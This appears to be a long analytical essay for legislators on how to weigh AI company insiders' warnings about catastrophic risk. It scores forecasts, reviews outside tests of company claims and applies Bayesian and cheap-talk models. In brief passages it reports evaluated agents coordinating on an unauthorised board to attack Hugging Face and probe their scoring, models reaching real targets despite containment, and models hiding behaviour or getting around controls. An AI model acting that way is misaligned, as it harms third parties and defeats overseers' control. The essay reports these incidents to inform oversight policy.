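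The response rate matters as much as the answers. Suppose 60% of those who reply put the chance of extinction within a decade at 10% or more. If 80% of the staff replied, the share for the whole company is between 48% and 68%, depending on what the others think. If only 10% replied, as in Field's survey, it could be anywhere from 6% to 96%. Researchers can narrow the range by assuming that the people who didn't reply resemble those who did, but that assumption is risky on this subject.

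The letter has no way to record disagreement, and Field's survey reached few people in industry, so neither corrects for who speaks out. A legislator could ask each frontier company whether it has ever polled its staff about catastrophic risk, and request the question, the results and the response rate. A company's refusal to share the results of such a poll would also be informative.

A survey of current staff leaves out people who never joined and people who left, though exit surveys would help with the second group. Researchers could ask new employees for an estimate of the risk in their first week and again a year later, to separate what they learned inside the company from what they already believed. Even then, a change might come from the company's culture rather than from evidence they saw there.

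The independent evaluators whom Amodei and Altman have promised to admit could provide a cleaner test of whether insiders' fear comes from what they have seen. A government could choose some evaluators who expect catastrophe and some who think the danger is overblown, record their estimates of the risk before they start, and ask again after they have spent six months with the unreleased models and internal test results. If the sceptics became much more worried, that would be good evidence that it does.

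## Checking insiders' claims against their record and outside evidence

Legislators can check some insiders' claims from outside, though nobody has yet sent sceptics and pessimists into an AI company to see whose minds change. If an insider has forecast what AI will be able to do by a certain date, legislators can check the forecast when that date arrives. If an insider describes what a model can do now, they can ask whether anyone outside the company has tried it. Neither method works for an estimate of the probability of catastrophe, so legislators can only compare it with the estimates of people who have less at stake.

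### Choosing which forecasts to score

A few accurate examples don't show how often insiders' forecasts are right, because anyone can make insiders look foolish or far-sighted by choosing which ones to quote. A critic might cite Elon Musk, who said in April 2019 that Tesla would have over a million robotaxis on the road the following year. Tesla opened a small robotaxi service in Texas in June 2025, with an employee in each car. The critic might add Geoffrey Hinton, who said in 2016, while working at Google, that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. American hospitals were still short of radiologists in 2025. An admirer might recall that Anthropic's founders bet early, and correctly, that models would improve steadily with more data and computing power.

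People also exaggerate old misses when they retell them. For the Open Philanthropy Project, Luke Muehlhauser (2016) checked the original sources of early AI forecasts. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average human was three to eight years away. Minsky denied saying it, and the article carelessly called Alan Turing "Ronald". Carlini (2025), in *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"*, still repeats the quotation as a famous failed forecast.

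Other failed predictions are real, such as Herbert Simon's 1957 claim that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, when it took forty. But Muehlhauser also found a 1972 survey of 67 computer scientists in which 42% expected human-level machines to take more than fifty years, and people rarely quote those longer forecasts.

A fairer method is to score every forecast a speaker made on one occasion. The Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025) transcribes a talk on 10 March 2025 in which Amodei made several forecasts.

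| What Amodei said | When it was due | What has happened |
|---|---|---|
| AI will be writing 90% of code | June to September 2025 | Roughly half of Anthropic's shared code in October 2025, over 80% in May 2026 |
| AI may be writing essentially all code | March 2026 | Not true of Anthropic as a whole, but he only said "may" |
| Anthropic's models may reach its third safety level, at which they could help an unskilled person make a weapon of mass destruction | End of 2025 | In May 2025 Anthropic applied that level's safeguards to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution, without concluding that the model had reached it |
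| Models will match Nobel prizewinners in many fields and do any job a person can do on a computer | March 2027 to March 2029, with 70–80% confidence | Not yet due |

Amodei also told the audience that around 2019 he and his colleagues had predicted models that would earn billions of dollars and help people write code. The prediction came true, but he didn't point to a dated record of it, so it doesn't belong in the table.

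### Ninety per cent of the code

The forecast about code is the most useful of the four because it has a number and a deadline, but it is still open to argument because Amodei didn't specify whose code he meant or how to count it. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, scored it seven months later in *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*. He read it generously, as a claim about Anthropic alone. From public statements and private conversations with staff, he concluded that AI wrote about 50% of the code that Anthropic merged, meaning added to a codebase that other employees use. A minority of teams had reached 90%. If he included scripts that people ran once and threw away, the company-wide share was probably closer to 90% than to 50%.

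Greenblatt expected the forecast to come true after 9 to 15 months instead of 3 to 6, and later figures fit that fairly well. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May, 14 months after the talk. Anthropic's leaders had put the share at 90% or more, counting scripts and experimental code. The company adds that Claude wrote some of the lines not credited to Claude, and that software automatically generated some of the others.

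So Amodei was several months too early on the stricter count. But he was much closer to the truth about Anthropic than anyone who dismissed the forecast as hype, because Claude's share had been in the low single digits before February 2025. According to Fortune (2025), IBM's chief executive forecast 20–30% in the same week. His figure may have been more accurate for the software industry as a whole, but nobody has measured the industry-wide share well. Fortune (2026) cites a study in *Science* that attributed about 29% of new American Python functions on the code-sharing site GitHub to AI, but its data end in 2024, before either forecast. *Claim Chowder* (2026), a Daring Fireball post by a writer who had saved Amodei's forecast for a year expecting to laugh at it, judged it wrong mainly because it was too facile.

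Amodei's later comments are more troubling than the delay. In October 2025 he told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic. When Benioff asked whether he meant all the company's code, he replied that he meant many teams, "not uniformly". Greenblatt worried more about this than about the original forecast, because Anthropic's plan for reducing catastrophic risk depends partly on people trusting what it reports about its models. He advises readers to give little weight to Amodei's off-the-cuff remarks and much more to precise claims in Anthropic's formal safety documents. Greenblatt still takes the danger seriously, and puts the chance that misaligned AI takes over the world within ten years at about 20%.

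In 2026 Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the technology had advanced about as he expected, give or take a year or two. That margin is longer than the three to six months this forecast covered, though it would hardly matter in a forecast about the 2040s.

Even an accurate count of code is a poor measure of how much faster the work goes. When Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff in March 2026, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with its best model as they would without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, and cites research by the testing nonprofit METR showing that developers overestimate how much AI helps them. In METR's 2025 trial, experienced programmers believed that AI had made them 20% faster when it had slowed them down by 19%. The tools have improved a great deal since then, but the trial shows that people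 can misjudge their own productivity without any motive to mislead.

### OpenAI's research intern

In October 2025 Sam Altman said that OpenAI aimed to have an AI system that could work as a research intern by September 2026, and a true automated researcher by March 2028. He warned that the company might totally fail at this. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, reports that the company has met the first goal "according to our measurements". It defines an intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

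Altman deserves some credit for naming a month in advance. But OpenAI wrote the definition of an intern, ran the measurements and graded the result, partly by using an AI system to judge whether agents had succeeded. Over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. That doesn't contradict the claim, since interns need supervision, but the definition describes tasks that take a few days, and these were shorter. OpenAI also reported that its agents do 3.1 workdays of effort for every human workday. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* (2026) points out that this measures how much work the company hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

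The announcement is good evidence that OpenAI's researchers now delegate a lot of work, but weak evidence that the system does a few days' research well. A better test for the 2028 goal would be for outside scientists to write and seal a list of research tasks now, then judge the system's attempts in 2028.

### Outsiders have mostly guessed too low

In late 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of AI experts and superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate short-term forecasts, how well the best AI system would do on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert forecast was 14% for 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that the test set had only 15 problems, so the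 model had solved five, but it still reached 33% about five years ahead of the median forecast.

In the spring, the panel also forecast the longest software task, measured by how long it would take a human expert, that AI could complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a median expert forecast of 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR credited a new Anthropic model with 3 hours and 6 minutes.

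Carlini, a security researcher, made the same kind of mistake earlier. In talks he gave between 2018 and 2021, he treated language models as toys with no practical use, and he admits that he was clearly wrong. He published this admission three days after Amodei's talk and a week before starting work at Anthropic. He suggests that anyone who believes these models have a fundamental limit should write down now which achievement would change their mind. Someone who expects superintelligence by 2028 could likewise write down which failure would count against that prediction.

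Critics can also be wrong about how well AI works now. In a *New York Times* article, Gary Marcus cited a finding that 95% of companies that tried AI pilot projects got little or no return. Understanding AI, a newsletter, checked the underlying study and found that the 95% referred to custom-built business tools. Pilots with general-purpose models such as ChatGPT succeeded 40% of the time. The same article reports that Andrej Karpathy, an OpenAI co-founder who had left the company, thought the need to raise money had pushed AI leaders to make unrealistic promises. He expected useful agents to take a decade, while others had said a year.

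*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts fell far short of AI company leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. The median expert now expects AGI in 2050, if it comes this century, under a demanding definition: AI must outperform nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Amodei's date for something comparable is about twenty years earlier. On the shorter forecasts that have come due, progress has been slower than Amodei predicted and faster than the panel's median forecasts. A legislator could reasonably expect the same next year, although this pattern rests on only a handful of cases. Narayanan and colleagues think that industry leaders are no better informed than anyone else, and Amodei's missed deadlines support that view more than the panel's record does.

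### What happens when outsiders test a claim

Outsiders can test a claim about a current model much sooner than they can check a forecast. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and limited access to it, saying the model was dangerously good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The UK's AI Security Institute had it attack a simulated company network, a task with 32 steps from initial reconnaissance to complete control. The model completed the task in 3 of 10 attempts, and in 6 of 10 in a later round. If its true success rate hadn't changed, chance alone would produce a gain that large about one time in five, so the apparent improvement is less informative than the first result. The simulated network had no defenders watching for intruders, so Anthropic's claim held up for poorly defended networks, but the test didn't show what the model could do to a well-defended one.

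Anthropic's claims about particular flaws are harder to assess. When it introduced the model, the company reported thousands of serious vulnerabilities, but human experts had reviewed only 198 of the reports by then. They gave exactly the same severity rating as the model in 89% of those, which is encouraging if the 198 were typical. In June the company raised its count of high- and critical-severity flaws to more than ten thousand.

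Critics also doubted that Mythos was as special as Anthropic suggested. The security company AISLE gave eight much smaller models the code containing a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system that Anthropic had showcased, and all eight spotted it. But AISLE had isolated the relevant code for them, whereas Mythos had to find it. AISLE also sells a competing service. The flaw was real, but the experiment weakens the idea that only Mythos could have recognised it.

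In September OpenAI said that GPT-6 Astra "saturates" ARC-AGI-3, but the model's score depended on the software around it. The test is a set of small games without instructions, which players have to work out by experimenting, and people can solve all of them. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, published two scores in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Astra scored 99.9% with features that OpenAI had designed to manage what the model keeps in memory, and 62.7% on the foundation's standard set-up for comparing companies. Both scores are genuine. The higher one is useful for judging what OpenAI's whole system can do, and the lower one for comparing Astra with its rivals. Even the lower score was a huge advance on the best score in March, which was 0.5%.

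Anthropic's announcement on 23 September that Claude had helped to discover a novel enzyme system led to an argument over credit. *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (*The New York Times*, 2026) reported that a group in Copenhagen had been studying the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. "Helped" may be fair, but an investor who read the announcement could easily have thought that Claude worked more independently. Transcripts of the sessions would show what Claude contributed.

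In these cases, examination tended to weaken the companies' claims, but none was invented. The attack on the simulated network was real but met no resistance, Astra's score fell by more than a third, and Claude had a good deal of help. Four or five well-known examples can't show how often this happens, especially as journalists prefer to write about disputes, but they suggest that a legislator should believe that something happened and ask under what conditions.

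All of these claims made a product look impressive. Outsiders have tested reassurances less, partly because it is harder to show that a model won't do something. When OpenAI and Anthropic ran their hacking evaluations this year, both assumed that the models couldn't reach real targets, and both were wrong. A company's claim that it has contained a model therefore needs at least as much checking as its claim that the model is dangerous.

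### Putting evaluators inside the companies

A company usually decides what outside testers see and when. The embedded evaluators Amodei has proposed could verify some of the most important testimony directly, because they would have much the same access as staff. An evaluator could check whether Claude writes 80% of the merged code, read the exchanges behind the enzyme discovery, and watch an unreleased model work out that it is being tested, which Coxon called a daily fact.

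METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) examined records of the attack on Hugging Face. It reported that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board they weren't supposed to have, and that about 700 had joined in the attack. The agents seemed to be trying more to understand how the evaluation would score them than to steal the answers. No outsider could have learned that from Hugging Face's side of the break-in. But METR investigated after the event and depended on OpenAI for the records.

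An outside evaluator's report is better evidence than the company's own claims only if the evaluator can choose what to examine, see the original logs instead of summaries, and publish without the company's permission. An evaluator whom Anthropic can dismiss for a harsh report has an incentive to write a mild one, as does an auditor whose client can dismiss them. Evaluators may also come to share the outlook of the company's staff after working alongside them for a year, so rotating the evaluators would help.

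Anthropic and OpenAI have only partly fulfilled their September pledges. Anthropic's contract with Accenture shows that it is willing to pay, but the pledge was about access, and only the evaluators can confirm that they have it. A legislator shouldn't count either promise as kept until an evaluator has published findings the company would have preferred to keep private, or has at least said publicly that nobody stopped it from looking.

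Evaluators will help much less with estimating the chance of extinction, because they will have to rely on judgement as much as Hubinger does.

### Comparing estimates of catastrophe

Since nobody can score these estimates, another check is whether people with less at stake give similar ones. The comparison is difficult because researchers have asked different questions. Some asked about extinction and others about a million deaths, and some set a five-year deadline while others set none.

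| Who | When they answered | The outcome | By when | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | September 2026 | AI kills all humans | Within a decade | Over 10% |
| AI researchers, AI Impacts survey | 2023 | AI advances cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" | No date | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| International experts, Delphi study | Late 2025 | Dangerous AI capabilities cause, for example, over 1 million deaths or over $100 billion in losses | Late 2030 | Mean 21.5% |
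| Domain experts, forecasting tournament | 2022 | AI causes human extinction | 2100 | Median 3% |
| Superforecasters, same tournament | 2022 | AI causes human extinction | 2100 | Median 0.38% |
| Concerned experts, follow-up to the tournament | 2023 | AI causes an existential catastrophe | 2100 | 20% |
| Sceptics, same follow-up | 2023 | AI causes an existential catastrophe | 2100 | 0.12% |

The AI Impacts question, which Kestin and Soares reproduce, includes a future in which people survive but permanently lose control of their affairs. That outcome is broader than the one Hubinger described, so it should be more likely. Half of the 1,321 researchers answered 5% or less, but a minority gave figures high enough to pull the average above 16%, so a campaigner can truthfully quote either the median or the mean.

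Small changes in a question's wording can produce logically inconsistent estimates. In the 2022 AI Impacts survey, the median probability given for extinction through loss of control of AI was twice the median for extinction caused by AI in any way, even though the first outcome is one version of the second and can't be more likely. Mentioning loss of control probably made the danger easier to imagine. Estimates this sensitive to wording can't be precise, and Hubinger's may be just as sensitive.

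The highest figure from a large group comes from Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They ran a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and revise their answers over several rounds. The 272 participants gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years if companies and governments carried on as usual. With practical safeguards in place, five still exceeded 10%.

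Those figures are about much smaller disasters than Hubinger's, though they sound more alarming. A million deaths is about one in 8,000 people worldwide, and a single hurricane can cost $100 billion. The scale also included damage such as the collapse of democratic institutions, and the researchers acknowledge that experts may have had different harms in mind.

The total is also hard to believe if the risks are independent. If 18 such risks each had a 10% chance of happening within five years, the chance of at least one happening would be 85%. The risks overlap heavily, since a cyberattack could count under several headings, so the experts may have meant a much lower total. But they estimated one risk at a time, and people who do that often don't notice what their answers add up to.

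The participants may not all have been disinterested either. The core research team declared no competing interests but noted that some panellists might work for organisations with a commercial or policy stake in AI. The panellists answered anonymously, so they at least couldn't use the survey to impress an employer.

### A tournament that didn't produce agreement

The people with the least at stake are probably the superforecasters in the Existential-Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. The tournament rewarded 89 superforecasters and 80 experts in fields from AI to nuclear war for accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. The median expert put the chance of extinction from any cause by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%, according to *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. Longterm Wiki's *XPT (Existential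 Risk Persuasion Tournament)* (2026) lists estimates for extinction caused by AI of 3% for the experts and 0.38% for the superforecasters. Saeri and colleagues also cite roughly 3%.

A legislator can compare these estimates with Hubinger's despite the different dates, because extinction within a decade can't be more likely than extinction by 2100. Even if the experts and superforecasters placed all of the danger in the next ten years, the experts' figure would be less than a third of his, and the superforecasters' less than a twenty-fifth. The gaps would be much larger if they spread the danger over the century. But Hubinger gave his estimate four years later, and AI improved greatly in that time.

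The forecasters themselves underestimated that improvement. The superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that an AI system would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which two companies' models did in July 2025. By then the Forecasting Research Institute could score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions, according to its *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The institute hoped to learn whether people who forecast the near future well also hold particular views about extinction, because such a link would be a reason to prefer one camp.

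The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the superforecasters and the experts were about equally accurate, and that both groups did much better than educated members of the public. These results give a legislator no reason to trust one group over the other, though their estimates of the risk of extinction from AI differ eightfold.

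Underestimating AI's progress only partly implies underestimating its danger. Faster progress brings powerful systems sooner and leaves less time to prepare, but it doesn't show that such systems will turn on people or that nobody will be able to stop them. The panel's recent answers suggest that forecasters are changing their minds about AI's importance. Between mid-2025 and spring 2026, superforecasters raised their average expectation of AI's impact by 2040 from 7.50 to 7.89 on a ten-point scale, where eight is comparable to electricity. Experts raised theirs from 7.86 to 8.06. The scale measures how much AI will change society, not whether it will do harm, so these answers bring the forecasters only a little closer to Hubinger's view.

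The Forecasting Research Institute later brought together 22 people from the two extremes to find out why they disagreed. The concerned group, all domain experts, gave a 20% chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, and the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12%. The participants then looked for cruxes, questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds the most. The answer to even one of the best cruxes would be expected to narrow the gap of about 20 percentage points by only about one point. After weeks of discussion, neither side had moved much towards the other.

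The two groups agreed more about the distant future. Over the next thousand years, the sceptics put the chance of AI causing extinction, a major fall in population or widespread misery at 30%, and the concerned group put it at 40%. Much of their disagreement was therefore about how quickly AI would become powerful and how well people would respond, and less about whether it could ever do terrible harm. Amodei's and Hubinger's warnings are mostly about the speed. Even someone who trusts the superforecasters more about this century can't cite them as saying that the danger is imaginary.

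These groups differ in more than their financial interests. A superforecaster who has never trained a model has no shares to protect, but doesn't know what Hubinger knows about his team's results. The concerned experts arrived at 20% without needing to work at an AI company, which counts against the theory that only commercial motives produce such figures. Their independence from AI companies doesn't show that they are right, because many had built careers around the risk.

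### Engineers and managers at NASA

An organisation's own people can disagree even more widely than these forecasters. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in January 1986. In an appendix to its report, he found that estimates within NASA of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew on a given flight ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. Working engineers gave the higher estimates, and management gave the very low ones. Feynman worked out that at 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

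Everyone involved worked for NASA and could in principle see the same records, yet their estimates of the risk of losing a shuttle differed by a factor of a thousand. A listener who deferred to insiders would still have had to choose between those estimates. By the time the shuttle retired in 2011, NASA had lost two in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68, which was close to the engineers' estimate.

The pattern at AI companies differs from the one at NASA, so NASA's example doesn't show that people should trust AI engineers over their managers. Amodei runs his company and is among the most worried, and the industry engineers in Field's survey were much calmer than the safety researchers. An AI executive's interests are also less clear than those of NASA's managers, who had flights to schedule and a budget to defend in Congress.

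Feynman's way of checking the estimates, which was to ask where each one came from, is easier to copy. A safety officer had studied nearly 2,900 earlier rocket launches and found that about 1 in 25 failed. He reasoned that a mature rocket with specially selected parts might get close to 1 in 100. The managers had no comparable basis for their figure of 1 in 100,000. They had also seen hot gas erode the rubber seals on the shuttle's booster rockets during earlier flights, but they treated the erosion as acceptable because those shuttles came home, and then a seal failed completely on *Challenger*.

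AI has no equivalent of the 2,900 launches, so nobody can calculate Hubinger's figure the way the safety officer calculated his. But AI companies have had incidents something like the eroded seals, in which models hid their behaviour or got around controls without doing lasting damage. A committee could ask each company to list those incidents and explain why it carried on after each one. If Congress had asked NASA the same questions in 1985, the answers would have worried it more than any estimate NASA's managers offered.

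## Calculating how far a warning should move an estimate

A legislator who knows what a speaker gains, and which of the speaker's claims have held up when checked, still has to decide how far to change her mind. Arithmetic can help, mainly because it makes her state judgements she would otherwise make without noticing. The numbers below are illustrative unless they have a source. Nobody has measured, for example, how often AI researchers warn of dangers that turn out to be small.

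### Bayes' rule in odds form

Bayes' rule is the theorem of probability that governs how new evidence should change a credence. It is easiest to use with odds, which divide the chance that a claim is true by the chance that it is false. A credence of 30% is odds of 30 to 70, or about 0.43. The rule is:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of getting the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of getting it if the claim is false.

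Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe in the next decade is either high (10%) or low (0.1%), and the legislator is 30% confident that it is high. She then hears one of three warnings.

| Warning | Chance of hearing it if the risk is high | Chance of hearing it if the risk is low | Likelihood ratio | Her credence afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An executive expresses alarm in an interview | 60% | 30% | 2 | 46% |
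| An executive who always expresses alarm before a share sale does so again | 90% | 90% | 1 | 30% |
| A researcher gives up valuable shares to warn the public | 30% | 5% | 6 | 72% |

For the first warning, she multiplies 0.43 by 2 to get odds of 0.86, which is a probability of 0.86 divided by 1.86, or 46%. The researcher's warning moves her estimate the most because she would be six times as likely to hear it if the risk were high as if it were low. This holds even though the warning is unlikely in either case, since most frightened people keep their jobs.

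To estimate the chance of a catastrophe, she multiplies each possible risk by her credence in it and adds the results. At the start, she has 30% credence in a 10% risk and 70% credence in a 0.1% risk, so her estimate is about 3.1%. It is 4.7% after the executive's interview and 7.2% after the researcher's resignation.

A speaker's financial stake in the outcome affects the calculation only if it changes how likely the speaker is to give the warning when the risk is high or when it is low. Suppose an honest researcher would warn 60% of the time if the risk were high and 10% of the time if it were low, a ratio of 6. The legislator suspects the researcher may instead be a salesman who would warn regardless of the facts. If she puts the chance of that at one in five, the ratio falls to 2.4, and she ends up 51% confident that the risk is high, instead of 72%. If she puts it at one half, the ratio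 falls to 1.5 and her confidence to 38%.

Even a modest suspicion therefore greatly weakens the warning as evidence. An honest researcher rarely gives a false alarm in this example, so even a small chance of salesmanship would account for most of the false alarms. But however strongly she suspects that the speaker would warn regardless, her estimate shouldn't fall below the 30% she started with.

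The 5% in the table's last row is the figure most open to dispute. A warning can be false because the speaker is lying or because the speaker is honestly mistaken, and giving up shares is evidence only against lying. Suppose that only sincere believers resign, but that researchers come to believe in the danger 60% of the time when it is real and 30% of the time when it isn't. The ratio is then 2, however much money they give up, and the legislator's estimate should rise only to 46%. To reach 72% after Coxon's resignation, she would have to think that researchers rarely come to believe in the danger when it isn't real.

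She should also allow for the number of people who could have resigned. Suppose each of 1,000 researchers independently has a 0.3% chance of resigning in protest if the risk is high and a 0.05% chance if it is low. The ratio for any one of them is 6. But the chance that at least one resigns is 95% if the risk is high and 39% if it is low, a ratio of only 2.4. If she could count the resignations and found exactly one, her credence that the risk is high should fall to about 17%, because she would expect about three if it were high. A resignation that makes the news is therefore weaker evidence than the resignation of a researcher she had picked in advance.

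### Advice from a biased expert

So far the legislator has guessed how often the speaker would give a false warning. Game theorists can derive that rate from the speaker's interests. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) presents the standard model, in which an expert's interests only partly match the listener's.

In its simplest version, the truth is a number between 0 and 1 that only the expert knows, and every value is equally likely. For AI, 0 could mean that no precautions are needed and 1 that the strictest possible precautions are. The listener chooses a number and wants it to match the truth, while the expert wants it to be higher than the truth by a fixed amount, the bias. Each loses the square of the distance between the listener's choice and their own preferred number. The expert can say anything without penalty, the listener can't check it, and both know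 how large the bias is.

With a bias of 0.1, the expert can't credibly report an exact number. If the listener took reports at face value, an expert who knew the truth was 0.5 would say 0.6. A listener who expected this would subtract 0.1, so the expert would say 0.7, and so on until the numbers meant nothing.

The expert can still credibly say whether the truth is above or below 0.3. A listener who hears "below 0.3" chooses the middle of that range, 0.15, and one who hears "above 0.3" chooses 0.65. If the truth is exactly 0.3, the expert wants the listener to choose 0.4, which is halfway between 0.15 and 0.65, so the expert doesn't care which message to send. If the truth is 0.2, the expert wants 0.3, which is closer to 0.15 than to 0.65, and honestly says "below". If the truth is 0.5, the expert wants 0.6, which is closer to 0.65, and says "above". The expert wouldn't gain by lying in either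 case, so the listener can believe both messages. *Noisy talk* (Blume, Board and Kawamura, 2007) works through this example.

By the same reasoning, the dividing line for other biases is one half minus twice the bias, so it moves down as the bias grows and reaches zero when the bias is 0.25. At that bias or higher, the listener learns nothing, because the expert would say "above" whatever the truth. A smaller bias allows more detail. Heller (2026), in *Cheap talk and strategic communication*, calculates that an expert with a bias of 0.05 can distinguish three ranges, divided at 0.13 and 0.47, and that one with a bias of 0.01 can distinguish seven. Even the two-way message at a bias of 0.1 cuts the listener's average squared error from 0.083 to 0.031.

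*Signaling Games* (2007), Sobel's later survey of such models, adds the case of an expert who wants the listener to choose the highest possible number whatever the truth. Free talk from this expert conveys nothing. Sobel's example is a job applicant who would always claim the ability that earns the highest wage. The harshest accusation against AI companies is that they want the public as frightened as possible, and a company that did would be in the applicant's position. A researcher who wants people to worry somewhat more than the evidence warrants is like the expert with a bias of 0.1, and the listener can learn something from her. People who call every warning marketing treat this researcher like the applicant.

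### Why reassurance from an exaggerator is informative

In the example, the listener learns more from "below 0.3" than from "above 0.3". Before hearing either message, the listener would choose 0.5. "Above 0.3" raises that choice by 0.15 and leaves a range 0.7 wide, while "below 0.3" lowers it by 0.35 and leaves a range only 0.3 wide. So when someone tends to exaggerate a danger, the listener learns more from hearing them say it is small than from hearing them say it is large.

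Suppose a campaigner expresses alarm 95% of the time when a risk is high and 80% of the time when it is low. Alarm is then about 1.2 times as likely when the risk is high, so by Bayes' rule it raises the legislator's estimate from 30% to only 34%. If the campaigner is calm instead, her estimate falls from 30% to 10%, because calm is a quarter as likely when the risk is high (5%) as when it is low (20%).

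Coxon said on CNN that no current model could cause extinction. His interests pushed slightly towards alarm, so his calm about present models deserves more weight than his alarm about future ones. When someone's interests push towards calm, their alarm deserves more weight. A listener learns very little from Jensen Huang's "0% chance", but if he said he was frightened, that would be among the most informative statements anyone in the industry could make.

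Lying carries no penalty in Crawford and Sobel's model, whereas a researcher who exaggerates may lose colleagues' respect. Navin Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* adds a penalty for lying. In his model, experts routinely exaggerate, and a listener can correct for this when the claims are less extreme. But experts with the most alarming information all make the same extreme claim, so the listener again learns least from the most alarming warnings.

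The basic model also assumes that the expert and the listener both know the direction and size of the expert's bias, but nobody knows even the direction of Dario Amodei's. Blume and colleagues describe a version by Morgan and Stocken in which the listener is unsure how biased the expert is. In that version, an expert whose interests match the listener's can still convey low levels of danger exactly, because the listener doesn't suspect an exaggerator of understating the danger. This works only if the listener knows that any bias runs towards alarm, so it would help a listener judge a campaigner's estimate but not Amodei's.

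The models also give a reason to ask insiders to rank risks. *Signaling Games* describes research by Chakraborty and Harbaugh on experts who know about several issues at once. Under certain conditions, an expert can credibly rank the issues even when she couldn't credibly say how serious any of them is. A researcher who exaggerates every AI risk by a similar amount has no reason to put them in the wrong order. A legislator could therefore ask Anthropic's staff whether they worry more about engineered viruses or about losing control of a model, and trust that answer more than their probability estimate for either. The legislator would still have to check whether the staff have a stake in one particular risk, since an alignment researcher gains more when people worry about alignment.

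### Combining two probabilities

Insiders often give a number instead of a simple warning, and a listener who already has her own estimate needs a way to combine it with theirs. Suppose she puts the chance of extinction within a decade at 1% and hears Hubinger's figure, which she takes as 10%. Her 1% lies between the superforecasters' and experts' median forecasts in the 2022 tournament, although those forecasts ran to 2100.

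One common method is to average the log-odds, which are the logarithms of the odds. With two equally weighted estimates, the combined odds are the square root of the product of their odds.

| Step | No discount | Discount for exaggeration |
|---|---|---|
| Her odds, from 1% | 1/99 = 0.0101 | 0.0101 |
| Hubinger's odds, from 10% | 1/9 = 0.111 | 0.111 |
| Halve his odds | – | 0.0556 |
| Multiply the two and take the square root | 0.0335 | 0.0237 |
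| Convert back to a probability | 3.2% | 2.3% |

Halving Hubinger's odds, on the assumption that he overstates the danger about twofold, lowers her answer by less than one percentage point. Her choice of weights affects it more. The answer would be 3.5% if she gave his discounted estimate three quarters of the weight, and 1.5% if she gave it one quarter.

*Average probabilities, not log odds*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, uses the same two estimates to argue against this method. It recommends averaging the probabilities instead, which gives 5.5%. Suppose exactly one of three events must happen, and each of three experts gives a different event 50% and the other two 25% each. The log-odds average for every event is 32.5%, so the three add up to 97.5% instead of 100%. Averaging the probabilities gives each event a third.

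The essay also describes a case where averaging probabilities is exactly right. One of two experts has taken all the evidence into account, the other adds nothing, and the listener has no idea which is which, so she should give each a 50% chance of being the informed one. When log-odds are averaged instead, a single extreme estimate can outweigh everyone else's. If Hubinger says 10% and somebody else says one in a billion, the log-odds average is about 0.001%, while the ordinary average is 5%. Huang's 0% would make the log-odds average zero even if a thousand other people disagreed with him.

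Commenters on the essay defended averaging log-odds. One reported that it had done much better than averaging probabilities on the forecasts he cared about, and cited data from the forecasting site Metaculus. Another simulated experts who follow the same evidence but stop at different times. Those who see more of it tend to give more extreme forecasts, and averaging log-odds did better in the simulation because it gives those forecasts more influence. A third described a lottery in which nine people correctly put the chance of winning at one in 100 million and the tenth says one in ten. Averaging the probabilities gives 1%, which would make the ticket look like a bargain.

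Averaging log-odds also handles new evidence more consistently than averaging probabilities. *Aggregating forecasts*, another essay on LessWrong, discusses the requirement that the result be the same whether people update on new evidence before or after someone combines their estimates. Suppose an incident doubles both the listener's odds and Hubinger's. If she averages log-odds, the combined odds also double, whether the updating or the averaging comes first. If she averages probabilities, the order matters slightly: she gets 10.1% if both update first and 10.4% if she averages first.

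Log-odds has done well on questions where forecasts can be scored, but nobody can score forecasts of extinction, so there is little reason to be confident in either method for that question. A listener weighing a policy's costs against the harm it might prevent should look at both 3.2% and 5.5%, because the expected harm is proportional to the probability.

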